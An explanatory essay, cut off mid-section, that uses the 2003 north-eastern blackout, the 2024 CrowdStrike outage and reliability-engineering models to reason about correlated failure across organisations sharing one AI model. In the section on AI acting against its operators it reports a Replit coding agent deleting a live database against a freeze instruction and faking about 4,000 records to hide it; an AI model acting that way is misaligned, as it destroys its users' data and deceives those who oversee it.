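# Cascading outages in civilian systems as evidence about correlated AI failure

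## What makes failures happen together

When many organisations rely on the same AI model, one fault in it could in principle stop or mislead all of them at once. This would be a correlated failure, meaning that failures occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Engineers have studied such failures for decades in nuclear plants, power grids and computer networks. AI may now be prone to them because so few companies supply the models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insuring AI systems, cites a figure that three providers account for over 80% of deployments, and warns that a defect at any one of them would hit thousands of insured firms together.

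Much of the evidence on how AI systems might fail together comes from outages in older systems: the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada, the July 2024 outage that began at the security company CrowdStrike, and failures of cloud regions (groups of data centres in one area that a cloud provider runs as a unit). All of these can disrupt organisations such as airlines, banks or hospitals on the same day, but the failures reach them by different routes. A defence against one route may do nothing against another.

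### Four routes

In *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lecture slides on risk assessment, Rausand calls two failures A and B independent when P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B), and positively dependent when P(A and B) is greater than that product. Suppose two companies each fail on 1% of days. If their failures are independent, both are down on one day in 10,000. If both fail exactly when some third thing fails, both are down on one day in 100. These figures are the same whatever the third thing is, so the mechanism has to be examined separately.

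In a cascade, each failure causes the next by raising the load or stress on other parts. Rausand describes an item that fails and shifts its load to its neighbours, which then fail and shift theirs. The 2003 blackout spread this way, as overloaded power lines dropped out and left others to carry their current. A cascade can only happen when parts have too little spare capacity. Because the failures happen in sequence, someone can stop a cascade by cutting the load early enough.

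A common-cause failure needs no contact between the parts at all. A newspaper prints a cake recipe with the wrong amount of baking powder, and on Sunday cakes sink in hundreds of kitchens. Engineers divide the explanation in two. The root cause tells you why a given cake sank (the misprint). The coupling factor tells you why so many did (everybody used that recipe). Rausand's list of typical coupling factors is a list of samenesses: same design, same maintenance staff, same procedures, same location, same software. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, use the same division for software in digital control systems. Software couples unusually tightly, because its copies are identical in a way that two pumps from one factory never quite are; the CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million computers, by the count in Just Security's *Our Lives Depend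 on the Cloud. Now What?*

Otherwise separate systems can also stop working at the same time when they lose a shared dependency, a service they all need. When a water main bursts, every tap in the street runs dry, though there is nothing wrong with the taps. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1989 manual, *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, calls components in this state "functionally unavailable", meaning that they can operate but lack the input or support they need. The manual distinguishes this from failure, which requires repairing or replacing the component itself. The distinction affects the response, because sending a plumber to each house would not help, and the whole street has to wait for one crew to fix the main. Customers of a failed cloud region are in much the same position.

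Lastly, separate failures can have a common driver. After a night of hard frost, one neighbour's car will not start, another's pipes have burst, and a third has slipped on the step. The cold strained everything at once, but each thing failed at its own weak point, so replacing the car battery would not protect the pipes. Such cases can be hard to distinguish from common-cause failure. Rausand treats a damp room full of gas detectors as a common-cause case, although the damp only raises each detector's chance of failing and the failures may come far apart in time. A usable test is to classify failures as common-cause if one repair would have prevented them all. AI models from different companies may instead share a common driver. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) reports that commercial systems fail or succeed on the same cases more often than they would by chance.

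Real disasters combine these routes. In February 2021, Winter Storm Uri disrupted natural gas production in Texas, and the disruption spread to gas-fired power stations, the wider Texas grid, the water system and the petrochemical industry. *Resilience to High Consequence Cascading Failures of Critical Infrastructure Networks* calls the whole chain a cascade, as most people would. Under the narrower definitions, the storm was a common driver, and a power station with no gas had lost a dependency. The distinctions are useful because these failures have different remedies: winter-proof equipment for the frost, stored fuel for the power station, and spare capacity for the grid.

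### How the average hides the risk

If 100 organisations each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day, the expected number of failures is 100 × 0.01 = 1 a day. This holds whether or not the failures are independent, because the expected total is always the sum of the individual expected values.

The spread around that average depends on how the failures are linked. If the organisations fail independently, the number of failures per day follows the binomial distribution. The chance of exactly k failures is the number of ways to choose k organisations out of 100, times 0.01 to the power k, times 0.99 to the power 100 − k. Most days then have zero, one or two failures. The chance of ten or more on one day is about 8 in 100 million, or about once in 36,000 years. At the other extreme, the organisations fail only from a single shared cause, which takes down all 100 at once. On average, 99 days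 in 100 then have no failures, and on the remaining day all 100 organisations fail.

Most real systems fall somewhere between, and the simplest way to describe them is the beta-factor model, a formula from reliability engineering. If each part's total chance of failure is Q, a fraction beta of that chance comes from a cause that all the parts share, and the rest comes from causes specific to that part. So each part fails from its own causes with probability (1 − beta) × Q, and all of them fail together with probability beta × Q. With beta at 0.1 and Q at 1%, each of 100 organisations has a 0.9% chance of failing from its own causes, and there is a 0.1% chance that all 100 fail together.

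| 100 organisations, each failing on 1% of days | Average failures a day | Days with no failure | Days with ten or more failures | Days when all 100 fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 37% | about 8 in 100 million | effectively never |
| Beta = 0.1 | 1 | 40% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| One shared cause | 1 | 99% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

When a tenth of the failure risk is shared, a day with ten or more failures is about 13,000 times as likely as it would be if the organisations failed independently. The sharing is also easy to miss, because there is about a 69% chance that a whole year passes without a mass failure, and the record for such a year looks almost exactly like that of 100 independent organisations. A good track record is therefore weak evidence here. It is weakest when all the risk is shared, because those organisations have the most days without failures.

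This matters to insurers because they must hold enough money to cover the worst days, not just the average one. Suppose each failure costs $1 million. An insurer of all 100 organisations then pays out an average of $1 million a day in every row of the table. If failures are independent, a reserve of $10 million covers practically any day. With beta at 0.1, the insurer needs a reserve of $100 million, and will need all of it about once every three years. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* similarly argues that concentration among the few companies that supply AI models raises premiums and the capital that insurers must hold, and makes both harder to set.

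A beta of 0.1, or 10%, is at the top of the range for industrial safety equipment. The international standard IEC 61508 has a checklist of about 40 questions on topics such as physical separation, diversity of technology and differences in maintenance staff. According to Rausand, the answers lead to a beta between 0.5% and 5% for the logic units that determine when to shut a process down, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and the devices, such as valves, that carry out the shutdown. These ranges don't provide a figure for AI, but 100 organisations that all send their work to one model would do badly on the diversity questions.

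The formula also assumes that either one part fails or all of them do, which is crude. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's manual, it is reasonably accurate for groups of up to three or four parts and too pessimistic for larger groups. The example here has 100 organisations. A richer formula, the binomial failure rate model, has shocks that make each part fail with some probability. Suppose a shock arrives on one day in 500 and each organisation has a one-half chance of failing when it does. A tenth of each organisation's failures still come from the shared cause, but shocks now come twice as often and take down about 50 organisations instead of 100, which is still far more than would be likely to fail together if failures were independent.

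Rausand also warns about using beta to judge improvements. The formula holds each part's total failure probability, Q, fixed, so cutting beta from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the calculated probability of a private failure from 0.9% to 0.95%. But removing a shared cause from a real system should reduce total failures.

### Monoculture

A monoculture is the wide use of one product, model or method, which gives all its users the same weaknesses. The term comes from farming, where one disease can ruin a region that grows a single variety of a crop. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) applies it to algorithms, and defines a monoculture as many decision-makers using the same system, or systems that share components such as datasets or models. Competing products can therefore be part of the same monoculture if they are built on the same model.

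Algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without a shock like the blight in the farming example. Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised the idea in 2021, according to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026). *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* shows that a group can make worse decisions overall when all its members adopt one algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate for each member taken alone. If ten employers judge applicants by ten different and somewhat noisy methods, a good candidate whom one method underrates has nine more chances. If all ten use one better method, it makes fewer mistakes, but all ten employers underrate the same good candidates. According to DirectEmployers (2026), a Stanford study of 3.4 million job applicants found that, among employers who used the same vendor, people rejected for one role faced systematically higher rejection rates for others. This pattern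 alone does not prove the harm, since any competent screening would produce some of it by rejecting weak applicants repeatedly.

Monoculture also undermines the usual remedy of getting a second opinion. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that adding copies does not remove a flaw they all share. To a supervisor, a unanimous mistake looks the same as a confirmed answer. The institute's longer study, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), rates the risk highest when all the AI agents in a system (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) run on the same base model.

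### How a model reaches its users

A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Its provider runs many copies of the model by loading the same weights onto many computers, often in a cloud company's data centres. When a bank's software sends a request over the internet, the provider's system routes it to a copy with spare capacity, which computes a reply from the weights and the text of the request. The weights normally stay fixed during use, so the copies work on different tasks and text but share what the model learned in training. To update the model, the provider swaps the weights or changes the standing instructions and filters around them, and customers may receive the change without installing anything. A careful provider uses a staged rollout, releasing the change to a small share of users first, and keeps the old version ready for a rollback. *International AI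 Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists staged release and access through an online service among the practices that leave a developer more options when something goes wrong.

Organisations can fail together at each layer of this arrangement. The weights, and any update to them, can carry a common-cause fault. The provider's service is a shared dependency, and so is the cloud it runs on. *The State as Tenant* (Commuri, 2026) reports that three companies control 63% of global cloud capacity. If a developer publishes the weights, an organisation can run its own copy without the provider's service, but that copy keeps every flaw in the weights. Buying from two providers helps only if the two do not fail together, so *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) treats correlated failure across several models as a separate risk from dependence on one. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which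 draws on the work of British financial regulators, observes that a single firm cannot see how much of its sector relies on the same model and cannot remove that reliance through its own controls.

### Unavailable, wrong, or acting against its operators

If a shared model becomes unavailable, everyone using it notices within minutes because their requests get no useful reply. Cloud outages are a close precedent for this loss of a shared dependency, which could cascade if the stranded customers all switch to another provider and overload it.

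A common-cause fault in a model's weights or in an update can make every copy give the same wrong answers. This is harder to notice than an outage, because every copy is still running and replying. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives a small example of a wrong answer: Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour it. That fault affected one company, but a fault in a shared model could be present in thousands of places. It would not necessarily appear in all of them on the same day, since each copy receives different questions and a rare question may take months to come up. The example of gas detectors in a damp room therefore fits this case better than the beta-factor model, in which either one component fails or all of them do.

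An AI system acts against its operators when it takes actions that they did not authorise and would have stopped. The same insurance report describes a coding agent at the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite an instruction to freeze all changes, then faked about 4,000 records to cover it up. This incident also involved only one agent at one site. Identical weights are not enough to tell us whether many copies would do something similar together, because the copies have different tasks and opportunities. The 1989 nuclear manual covers part of this kind of failure, since it counts a component as failed if it operates when not required to, but mechanical components such as valves do not falsify records afterwards.

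## How an overload spread through the grid in 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003, the standard example of a cascade, cut off an estimated 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). Customers lost 61,800 megawatts of supply, and more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants shut down. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the cost in the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

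The cascade took about seven minutes and followed four hours of smaller faults. Most of these faults did not cause one another, but they used up the spare capacity that would have stopped the cascade and kept the people who could have acted from seeing that this capacity was gone.

### Why a lost line loads the others

In 2003 no grid could store much electricity, so generators had to produce it as customers used it. Operators also had little control over the route it took. Current divides among all the paths between generators and customers, and more of it takes the paths with lower impedance (opposition to alternating current). If one line disconnects, generators keep producing power and customers keep drawing it, so the current that line carried moves at once to the remaining lines, whoever owns them.

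Suppose three identical lines supply a city, and each can carry 400 MW. If the city uses 750 MW, each line carries 250 MW, and losing one leaves the other two with 375 MW each, which is within their limits. If the city uses 900 MW, each line carries only 300 MW, but losing one puts 450 MW on each of the others, and when one of those fails the last line is left with all 900 MW. The three lines can therefore safely deliver only 800 MW, the amount two can carry. Grid engineers use the term N-1 criterion for the requirement that the system stay within its limits after losing any one element. Under the rules of 2003, operators who had lost one element had 30 minutes to readjust the grid so that it could survive losing another.

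An overloaded line can keep working for a while. The current heats the metal, which expands, and the line sags. If it sags too close to a tree, current arcs to the ground. A protective relay, which measures the line's voltage and current, then opens switches that disconnect the line. Engineers say the line "trips". Tripping protects the line from damage and shifts its load to other lines.

### Four hours in Ohio

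The trouble began in the territory of FirstEnergy, the utility that supplied Cleveland and Akron. A regional body, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), was supposed to watch for problems that crossed between FirstEnergy and other utilities. MISO used a state estimator, a program that combines measurements into a consistent picture of the grid, and a companion program that tested what would happen if another line or plant failed.

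At about 12:15 the state estimator's results stopped matching the measurements, because it still counted a disconnected line as working. An analyst switched off the trigger that ran the program every five minutes, fixed the problem, forgot to switch the trigger back on, and went to lunch. At about 14:40 someone noticed it was still off. By then another line had hit a tree, the program did not have that line's status either, and it failed again. MISO did not have both programs running normally until 16:04.

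At 13:31 a 597 MW generating unit at Eastlake, on the shore of Lake Erie, shut down. It had been running hard to hold up sagging voltages around Cleveland, and its protection disconnected it before it could overheat. FirstEnergy replaced the lost output with imported power, which increased the current on the lines into the city. The extra current alone didn't exceed any limit. But in later simulations, the Task Force found that if Eastlake had still been running, the grid could have lost the first line in the table below and still met the N-1 criterion's emergency limits.

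At 14:14 the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stopped working, without any sign that it had. Over the next two hours the company lost four of its main 345-kilovolt lines.

| Time | Line | Load when it tripped | Why it tripped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:05:41 | Harding–Chamberlin | 44% of emergency rating | Touched a tree |
| 15:32:03 | Hanna–Juniper | 88% of emergency rating | Touched a tree |
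| 15:41:35 | Star–South Canton | 93% of emergency rating | Touched a tree for the third time that afternoon |
| 16:05:57 | Sammis–Star | Over 120% of rating | Relay reacted to the overload |

The three lines that touched trees were all within their emergency ratings, although people often describe the blackout as overloaded lines sagging into trees. The trees had grown too tall, and a crew working near the Hanna–Juniper line saw it make contact. FirstEnergy cleared its routes on a five-year cycle, which was normal for the industry. The Task Force names poor control of tree growth as the common cause of all three losses. One better programme of tree-cutting would have prevented them all, so the textbook cascade began with something close to a common-cause failure.

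Load did play a part. The Hanna–Juniper line took up the largest share of the load that Harding–Chamberlin had carried, so it ran hotter and sagged further. After Hanna–Juniper tripped, the estimated load on Star–South Canton rose from 82% to 120% of its normal rating, which was still within its emergency rating.

From 15:39 the overload spread to the smaller 138-kilovolt lines beneath the main network, and sixteen of them eventually failed. One of these, Dale–West Canton, carried 160 to 180% of its normal load for about 20 minutes before it sagged into a tree at 16:05:55, and the Sammis–Star line tripped two seconds later.

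### What the operators could not see

FirstEnergy's control room ran GE Energy's XA/21 system. Operators cannot watch thousands of readings at once, so they rely on alarms to tell them when a line disconnects or a voltage leaves its normal range. According to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug*, the alarm program had a race condition, a fault that appears only when two processes reach the same point at nearly the same moment. Two processes both gained permission to write to the same data and corrupted it. The alarm program then went into an infinite loop on one alarm and never got to the next.

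New events piled up while the alarm program was stalled, and at 14:41 the main server failed. The backup server took over with the program still stalled, so it failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08. Their checks showed that every process was running, and they thought the problem was fixed, but the alarms were still frozen. The technicians had not told the operators about the server failures, and the operators did not tell the technicians about the missing alarms until 15:42.

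The rest of the system still collected accurate data. If the operators had known that the alarms had failed, they could have checked the displays one by one. This would have been slow, because with both servers down, a screen could take up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual one to three. But no part of the system warned them when it failed, and a failed alarm panel looks the same as one with no alarms to show.

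Several people outside FirstEnergy's control room noticed signs of trouble. American Electric Power, a neighbouring utility, called at 14:32 and again at 15:19 about the Star–South Canton line, which had briefly tripped and reconnected. FirstEnergy's operator replied that he had no alarm, and American Electric Power dismissed its readings as a fluke. At 15:46 an operator at the Perry nuclear plant called for the third time and warned, "We ain't going to be here much longer". FirstEnergy's staff had begun to realise by then that something was badly wrong, but they thought most of the trouble was in someone else's system.

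Finding the bug took about eight weeks. Engineers had to add delays to the software to reproduce the failure, because the two processes collided only within a window of milliseconds. GE Energy's Mike Unum told The Register that the software had run for more than three million hours without this fault appearing, and doubted that more testing would have found it. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, disagreed, arguing that makers of critical systems ignore a large body of research on building reliable software. He said similar flaws had already brought down AT&T's telephone network in 1990 and the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, about ten years earlier. FirstEnergy's alarms had also failed before August 2003, though in other ways, so the company had reason to plan for losing them even if nobody could have predicted this bug.

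GE Energy sent a patch to more than 100 utilities that used the same product, none of which had reported the fault. Identical copies of the software had run with the same flaw for years without failing together, because the trigger was a rare coincidence of timing at one site. Copies of an AI model that share a flaw would likewise fail together only if something triggered it in many places at once.

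The Task Force found that the software failure alone did not explain the blackout. It named four groups of causes: FirstEnergy did not understand how weak its own system was, its operators did not know what was happening that afternoon, it had let the trees grow, and the regional bodies gave it too little help. The alarm failure belongs to the second group, where the Task Force also stressed that FirstEnergy had no procedure for checking that its tools worked and no backup for them. The evidence supports this conclusion, although the Task Force defined a cause partly by who had a duty to prevent it and so was always likely to blame organisations rather than code. MISO and American Electric Power kept receiving accurate data from FirstEnergy's system, and the phone calls gave FirstEnergy's operators enough clues to see that something was wrong. Working alarms would have given them an hour's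 notice between the loss of the first line and the last, but they had never trained on a simulator for such an emergency.

### The cut that would have stopped it

Operators could have relieved the overload by cutting off some customers, which engineers call load shedding. The Task Force calculated that dropping 1,500 MW around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57 would have kept Sammis–Star in service and prevented the wider blackout. That amount was about an eighth of what FirstEnergy was supplying that afternoon and about a fortieth of what the whole region lost a few minutes later.

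The investigators also modelled an earlier, smaller cut of 500 MW, made before Star–South Canton was lost at 15:41, and found that it would have prevented the later loss of Sammis–Star. They were less sure that it would have saved Star–South Canton, since a tree was already touching that line. All of these figures come from simulations, but the gap between 1,500 and 61,800 MW is so large that the main conclusion holds even if they are inexact.

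FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme for dropping customers around Cleveland when voltage fell, and its operators did not try to do it by hand. American Electric Power and its regional coordinator, PJM, spotted an overload on one line and began arranging to reduce it by 350 MW through the usual procedure for cutting back power sales between companies. Such changes usually take 30 to 60 minutes. This one would have achieved little anyway, because most of the power on the line was going to local customers and the procedure could cancel only sales between companies.

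An operator who sheds load is certain to cut power to thousands of people to prevent a wider blackout that may not happen. If the cut works, there may be no visible disaster to justify it. The Task Force recommended shielding operators from liability and retaliation when they shed load under approved guidelines.

### Seven minutes

The Sammis–Star line disconnected without touching a tree. Its relay measured high current and low voltage, as it would during a short circuit further along the network, and disconnected the line as designed. This cut the last 345-kilovolt route into northern Ohio from the south-east, so power for Cleveland flowed through western Ohio and Michigan instead.

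The grid settled for three minutes. Two more large lines in Ohio then tripped, at 16:08:59 and 16:09:06. Between 16:10:36 and 16:10:39, the main lines across Michigan tripped, along with the last large line from Cleveland east to Pennsylvania. The only major route left for power to reach Cleveland, Toledo and Detroit was the long way around Lake Erie, through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario. The flow from Ontario into Michigan jumped to 3,700 MW, then reversed less than two seconds later as parts of Ohio disconnected.

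Relays on the lines between Pennsylvania and New York reacted to the surge as they would to a short circuit. By 16:10:45 the north-east had separated from the rest of the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that serves the eastern two-thirds of the United States and much of Canada. The north-east had been importing power, so it now had too little generation. It broke into smaller islands, most of which went dark, and the cascade had ended by 16:13.

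Shared relay settings made the cascade faster. Between the loss of the Sammis–Star line and the split from Pennsylvania, thirteen important lines tripped because their relays were set to reach far beyond the line itself, as a backup in case other relays failed. These relays reacted to overloads as if they were distant short circuits. The Task Force calls them the "common mode of failure" that sped up the spread. Without those settings, each line might have held for another 20 or 30 minutes before it sagged into something below it, and operators might have had time to recognise the problem and cut load. The Task Force also states that human intervention cannot stop a cascade once it has started. That was true on the day partly because of these settings.

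The power plants had similar protection. Only 29 generating units had shut down by the time Cleveland lost its last large line to the east, and another 50 followed before the north-east split away. The remaining 431, or 84% of the total, shut down afterwards, often while automatic systems were still shedding load to bring the islands back into balance. Shutting down early protected expensive machines from damage, which later helped to restore power. But many plants had shut down automatically sooner than they needed to, and the Task Force concluded that this contributed to the blackouts in New York and Ontario.

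### Why it stopped

The blackout affected only about a tenth of the Eastern Interconnection's load, partly because a surge weakens as it travels. The lines to the south and west also had higher voltages and more connections, so each took a smaller share of the surge. The failure instead spread through the parts of Ohio and Michigan with the fewest lines.

Line trips also contained the damage. While Cleveland was still connected to Michigan, each lost line sent its load to another. Once every line between two regions had tripped, no load could pass between them, so the systems to the south and west remained intact. Québec was mostly unaffected because its main links to the rest of the grid use direct current, which transmits disturbances less easily.

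Inside the separated area, places could keep their power only if generation matched demand. North American grids run at 60 cycles a second, and the frequency falls when demand exceeds generation. Automatic systems then disconnect blocks of customers, beginning at about 59.3 cycles in New York. These systems disconnected 10,648 MW of demand in New York and 7,800 MW in Ontario. Most of both areas still lost power, but generation and demand balanced in most of New England and Canada's Maritime Provinces, which kept theirs. Operators in New York, New England and PJM's area had also prepared for a hot afternoon by raising voltages and keeping more reserves ready, which operators in Ohio had not done.

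### From the grid to the city

The blackout cut off a power supply that everyone outside the electricity industry depended on. In New York City, it stopped lifts, refrigerators and the pumps that supply water in buildings of more than six floors, according to *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*. None of this equipment had broken. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* reports 800 lift rescues. The subway also stopped, and hospital admissions for breathing problems rose.

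The two-day outage led to about 90 more deaths in New York City than expected, an increase of 28%, according to *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*. This implies that about 320 people would have died over those days without a blackout. Anderson and Bell (2012) used generalized linear models, a form of regression, to compare deaths during the outage with the number that would normally occur. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*, a study of nursing homes after a hurricane, describes their design and some of their results. Deaths from causes other than accidents rose by 25%, and the risk of death stayed high for the rest of the month. Accidental deaths rose by about 122%, according to *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*.

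The increase was largest among people aged 65 to 74. Researchers suggested that climbing stairs, walking long distances, slower ambulances and closed pharmacies may have contributed. These explanations are plausible, but a count of deaths cannot test them. The raised risk later in the month is harder to interpret because it could come from lasting harm or from something else that happened that August.

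Later blackouts also suggest that official death tolls are too low, though it is less certain by how much. Spain officially confirmed seven deaths from the power cut of 28 April 2025, which affected Spain and Portugal for about ten hours. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) estimated 147 excess deaths in Spain over three days, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −35 to 330, so this total is compatible with no effect. The estimate for people aged 65 to 84 is firmer, at 94 deaths with an interval of 63 to 125. The effect also depends on the circumstances. The Tokyo study that gives the figure for lift rescues in New York found that the outage it examined had little effect on mortality.

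### How large a cascade can grow

Ian Dobson and colleagues built a model that describes a cascade with two numbers, theta and lambda. *Robustness of Power-law Behavior in Cascading Failure Models* (2016) describes a disturbance that adds the same small load to every line in a large network. In the simplest version, the lines differ only in how much spare capacity they have, and those with the least fail. Theta is the average number of these initial failures. Each failed line then adds a little load to all the surviving lines, which causes lambda more failures on average. Those failures cause others in the same way, so mathematicians call this a branching process.

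On average there are theta failures in the initial round, theta × lambda in the next, theta × lambda² in the one after, and so on. If lambda is below 1, the rounds shrink and the average total is

theta + theta × lambda + theta × lambda² + … = theta / (1 − lambda).

With one initial failure and lambda at 0.5, the average cascade has 1 / (1 - 0.5) = 2 failures. With lambda at 0.95, it has 1 / (1 - 0.95) = 20. Small changes in lambda have a large effect when lambda is close to 1, so raising it from 0.95 to 0.98 increases the average from 20 failures to 50.

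The average cascade size also greatly understates the danger. Suppose that the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of this kind. With lambda at 0.5, the chance that one initial failure grows into 100 or more is about 2 in 100 billion. With lambda at 0.95, it is about 4 in 100. This increase in lambda makes the average cascade ten times as large, but it makes a cascade of 100 or more failures about two billion times as likely.

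Yet most cascades in the more dangerous grid still stay small. With lambda at 0.95, 39% stop at the initial failure and 53% involve no more than two failures. An operator could see dozens of small incidents and conclude that the grid contains failures well.

When lambda is exactly 1, cascade sizes follow a power law, so the chance of a large event falls slowly as its size increases. In the simulations of *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020), which used networks of 100,000 and 200,000 nodes, the chance of exceeding a given size falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of that size. A cascade is thus about a tenth as likely to exceed a size 100 times as large. When lambda is above 1, a cascade typically either dies out early or takes down a large part of the network.

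Real blackouts have a heavy tail of this general kind, meaning that huge ones are more common than a bell curve would predict. The Task Force lists the load lost in several blackouts before 2003: 12,350 MW in the western United States in December 1982, 11,850 MW there in July 1996, over 28,000 MW there a few weeks later, and 950 MW in the upper Midwest in 1998. The largest of these losses was less than half the loss in 2003, so anyone who in 2002 had treated it as the worst case would have been underprepared.

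This is a general problem with heavy tails. If the chance of exceeding a given size is inversely proportional to the square root of that size, doubling the length of the record roughly quadruples the largest event expected in it. The largest event so far is then a poor guide to how large an event can get, and longer records keep producing larger ones until the size of the system sets a limit. If the sizes of AI outages have a similar distribution, a few years of records would be a weak basis for estimating the worst one.

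Carreras and colleagues, who found a heavy tail in North American outage records, proposed that grids drift close to the critical value. In their account, growing demand uses up spare capacity until a blackout prompts investment, and then demand grows again. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* objects that it is not clear how this process works.

The branching model also leaves out almost everything the investigators reconstructed. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) acknowledges that the model does not represent the grid's layout, the physics of current or the operators, but argues that a validated model can still predict the total number of outages. The paper puts lambda below 1 for real blackouts because they always die out eventually. But a single value fits 2003 badly, because failures sped up as each loss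 left less spare capacity to absorb the next. They came many minutes apart at 15:30 and many per second at 16:10:40.

### Networks that depend on each other

The model can also describe two systems that damage each other. Suppose that each failure in a power grid or a communications network causes an average of 0.5 further failures in the same system and 0.3 in the other. Each failure then causes an average of 0.8 others in total, and cascades die out. If the average in the other system rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the total is 1.1 and a cascade can keep growing, even though it would die out in either system alone.

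*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009), by Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2010, models two networks, A and B, in which every node needs a partner in the other network. A node works only while it belongs to the largest connected cluster in its own network. Random damage removes some nodes from A, so their partners in B fail. This cuts other nodes in B off from the main cluster, their partners in A fail, and the damage goes back and forth until no more nodes fail. A later paper with the same title, *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), gives the example of power stations that need computer servers to control them, while the servers need the stations for electricity. In that example, the loss of one station leads to a blackout of more than half the system.

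The mathematics is short for networks with random links. Let k be the average number of links per node, p the share of nodes that survive the initial damage, and S the share that still works at the end. A single network satisfies

S = p × (1 − e^(−kS)),

where the bracket is the chance that a node has a link to the main cluster. With two interdependent networks, a node needs such a link in both, so the bracket appears twice:

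S = p × (1 − e^(−kS))².

When k = 4, S in the single network shrinks smoothly as the damage increases, and reaches zero only when 75% of the nodes have been removed. In the pair, about 31% of nodes still work when the initial damage has removed just under 39%, but slightly more damage makes S drop to zero in one step. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of this research, treats this abrupt collapse as the main difference between interdependent networks and isolated ones. An operator would get less warning, because the system still partly works until just before it stops completely.

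A single network copes better with random failures if a few nodes have very many links and most have few. Buldyrev and colleagues found that in their model this unevenness makes interdependent networks more fragile, because a well-connected node in one network can depend on a poorly connected node in the other.

Power engineers have objected to the model's assumption that a node fails when it loses its connection to the main cluster. In 2003, New England lost that connection but kept its power because it had enough generation for its own customers. Lines can also fail while fully connected if they carry too much current, and the next line to fail is not always next to the last one. *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph that is not the Actual Grid Topology* (2015) describes outages as spreading between neighbours on a map that links each line to the lines its loss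 tends to affect, rather than on the map of the wires. A model that follows the wires may therefore lead planners to protect the wrong places.

The objection also applies to the claim that coupling is dangerous. In 2017, Korkali and colleagues compared simple network models with simulations of actual power flows. When they coupled the grid to a communications network that helped control it during a cascade, more coupling made the grid less vulnerable in all but the most extreme case. The simple model had predicted the opposite because it included the ways a communications failure could harm the grid but left out the role of communications in controlling it.

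The Ohio evidence fits this objection better than it fits the abstract model. FirstEnergy had too little working communication between its computers, its staff and its neighbours, and the densely connected grids to the south and west absorbed the disturbance. But connections also carried the surge from Ohio through Michigan and Ontario to New York. Whether a link helps depends on what passes through it and whether that flow can be limited in an emergency. Québec's direct-current links limited the disturbance in 2003, but the Task Force notes that they cannot supply instant help when a region suddenly loses a generator.

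## How one faulty file stopped 8.5 million computers in 2024

On 19 July 2024, Windows computers at airlines, hospitals, banks and government agencies around the world crashed and would not restart. Each one crashed because it had received the same faulty file from CrowdStrike, a company that sells security software. The outage was an unusually clear example of a common-cause failure. The computers had not infected each other and, unlike the power lines in Ohio in 2003, none had to take on another's work, so disconnecting a computer from its crashed neighbours would not have protected it.

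CrowdStrike released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). In *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), Microsoft estimates that the file affected 8.5 million devices.

### Security software in the kernel

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, puts a program called a sensor on each computer to detect and block attacks. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the computer's memory, its devices and every other program. Most programs run outside the kernel, in user mode. If a word processor fails there, Windows closes it and the rest of the computer keeps running, but a failure in the kernel can stop the whole computer.

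Security companies accept this risk because the kernel gives their software more control. Pavel Yosifovich, a specialist in the design of Windows, told the trade publication Channel Dive that software in the kernel can examine a new process and end it before it does anything. Software in user mode learns of the process only after it has started, which may be too late. Malicious software can also disable a security program more easily if both run with the same privileges.

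CrowdStrike's kernel component loads early during startup so that it runs before most malicious software can. Loading this early made the crashed computers hard to repair.

### Two kinds of update

Before the outage, CrowdStrike updated the sensor in two ways, with very different precautions.

| | Sensor release | Rapid Response Content |
|---|---|---|
| What it contains | Program code | Rules for spotting suspicious behaviour, stored as data |
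| Main checks on each update | Automated and manual tests, plus Microsoft's certification tests | An automated validator |
| Who received it | CrowdStrike's own staff, then early adopters, then everyone | Everyone at once |
| Customers' choice | The latest version, or one or two versions behind | No equivalent choice |

The faulty file was Rapid Response Content, which CrowdStrike says is configuration data and contains no code. The sensor's kernel code reads these files, so a bad one can trigger a fault in that code. Microsoft's certification tests each sensor release with the content files current at the time, so it cannot cover files that CrowdStrike sends out later.

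Cautious customers could keep their computers two versions behind the latest sensor release, so that others would discover any faults first. This gave no protection on 19 July unless the older version predated 7.11, which CrowdStrike had released in February.

### Twenty values for twenty-one fields

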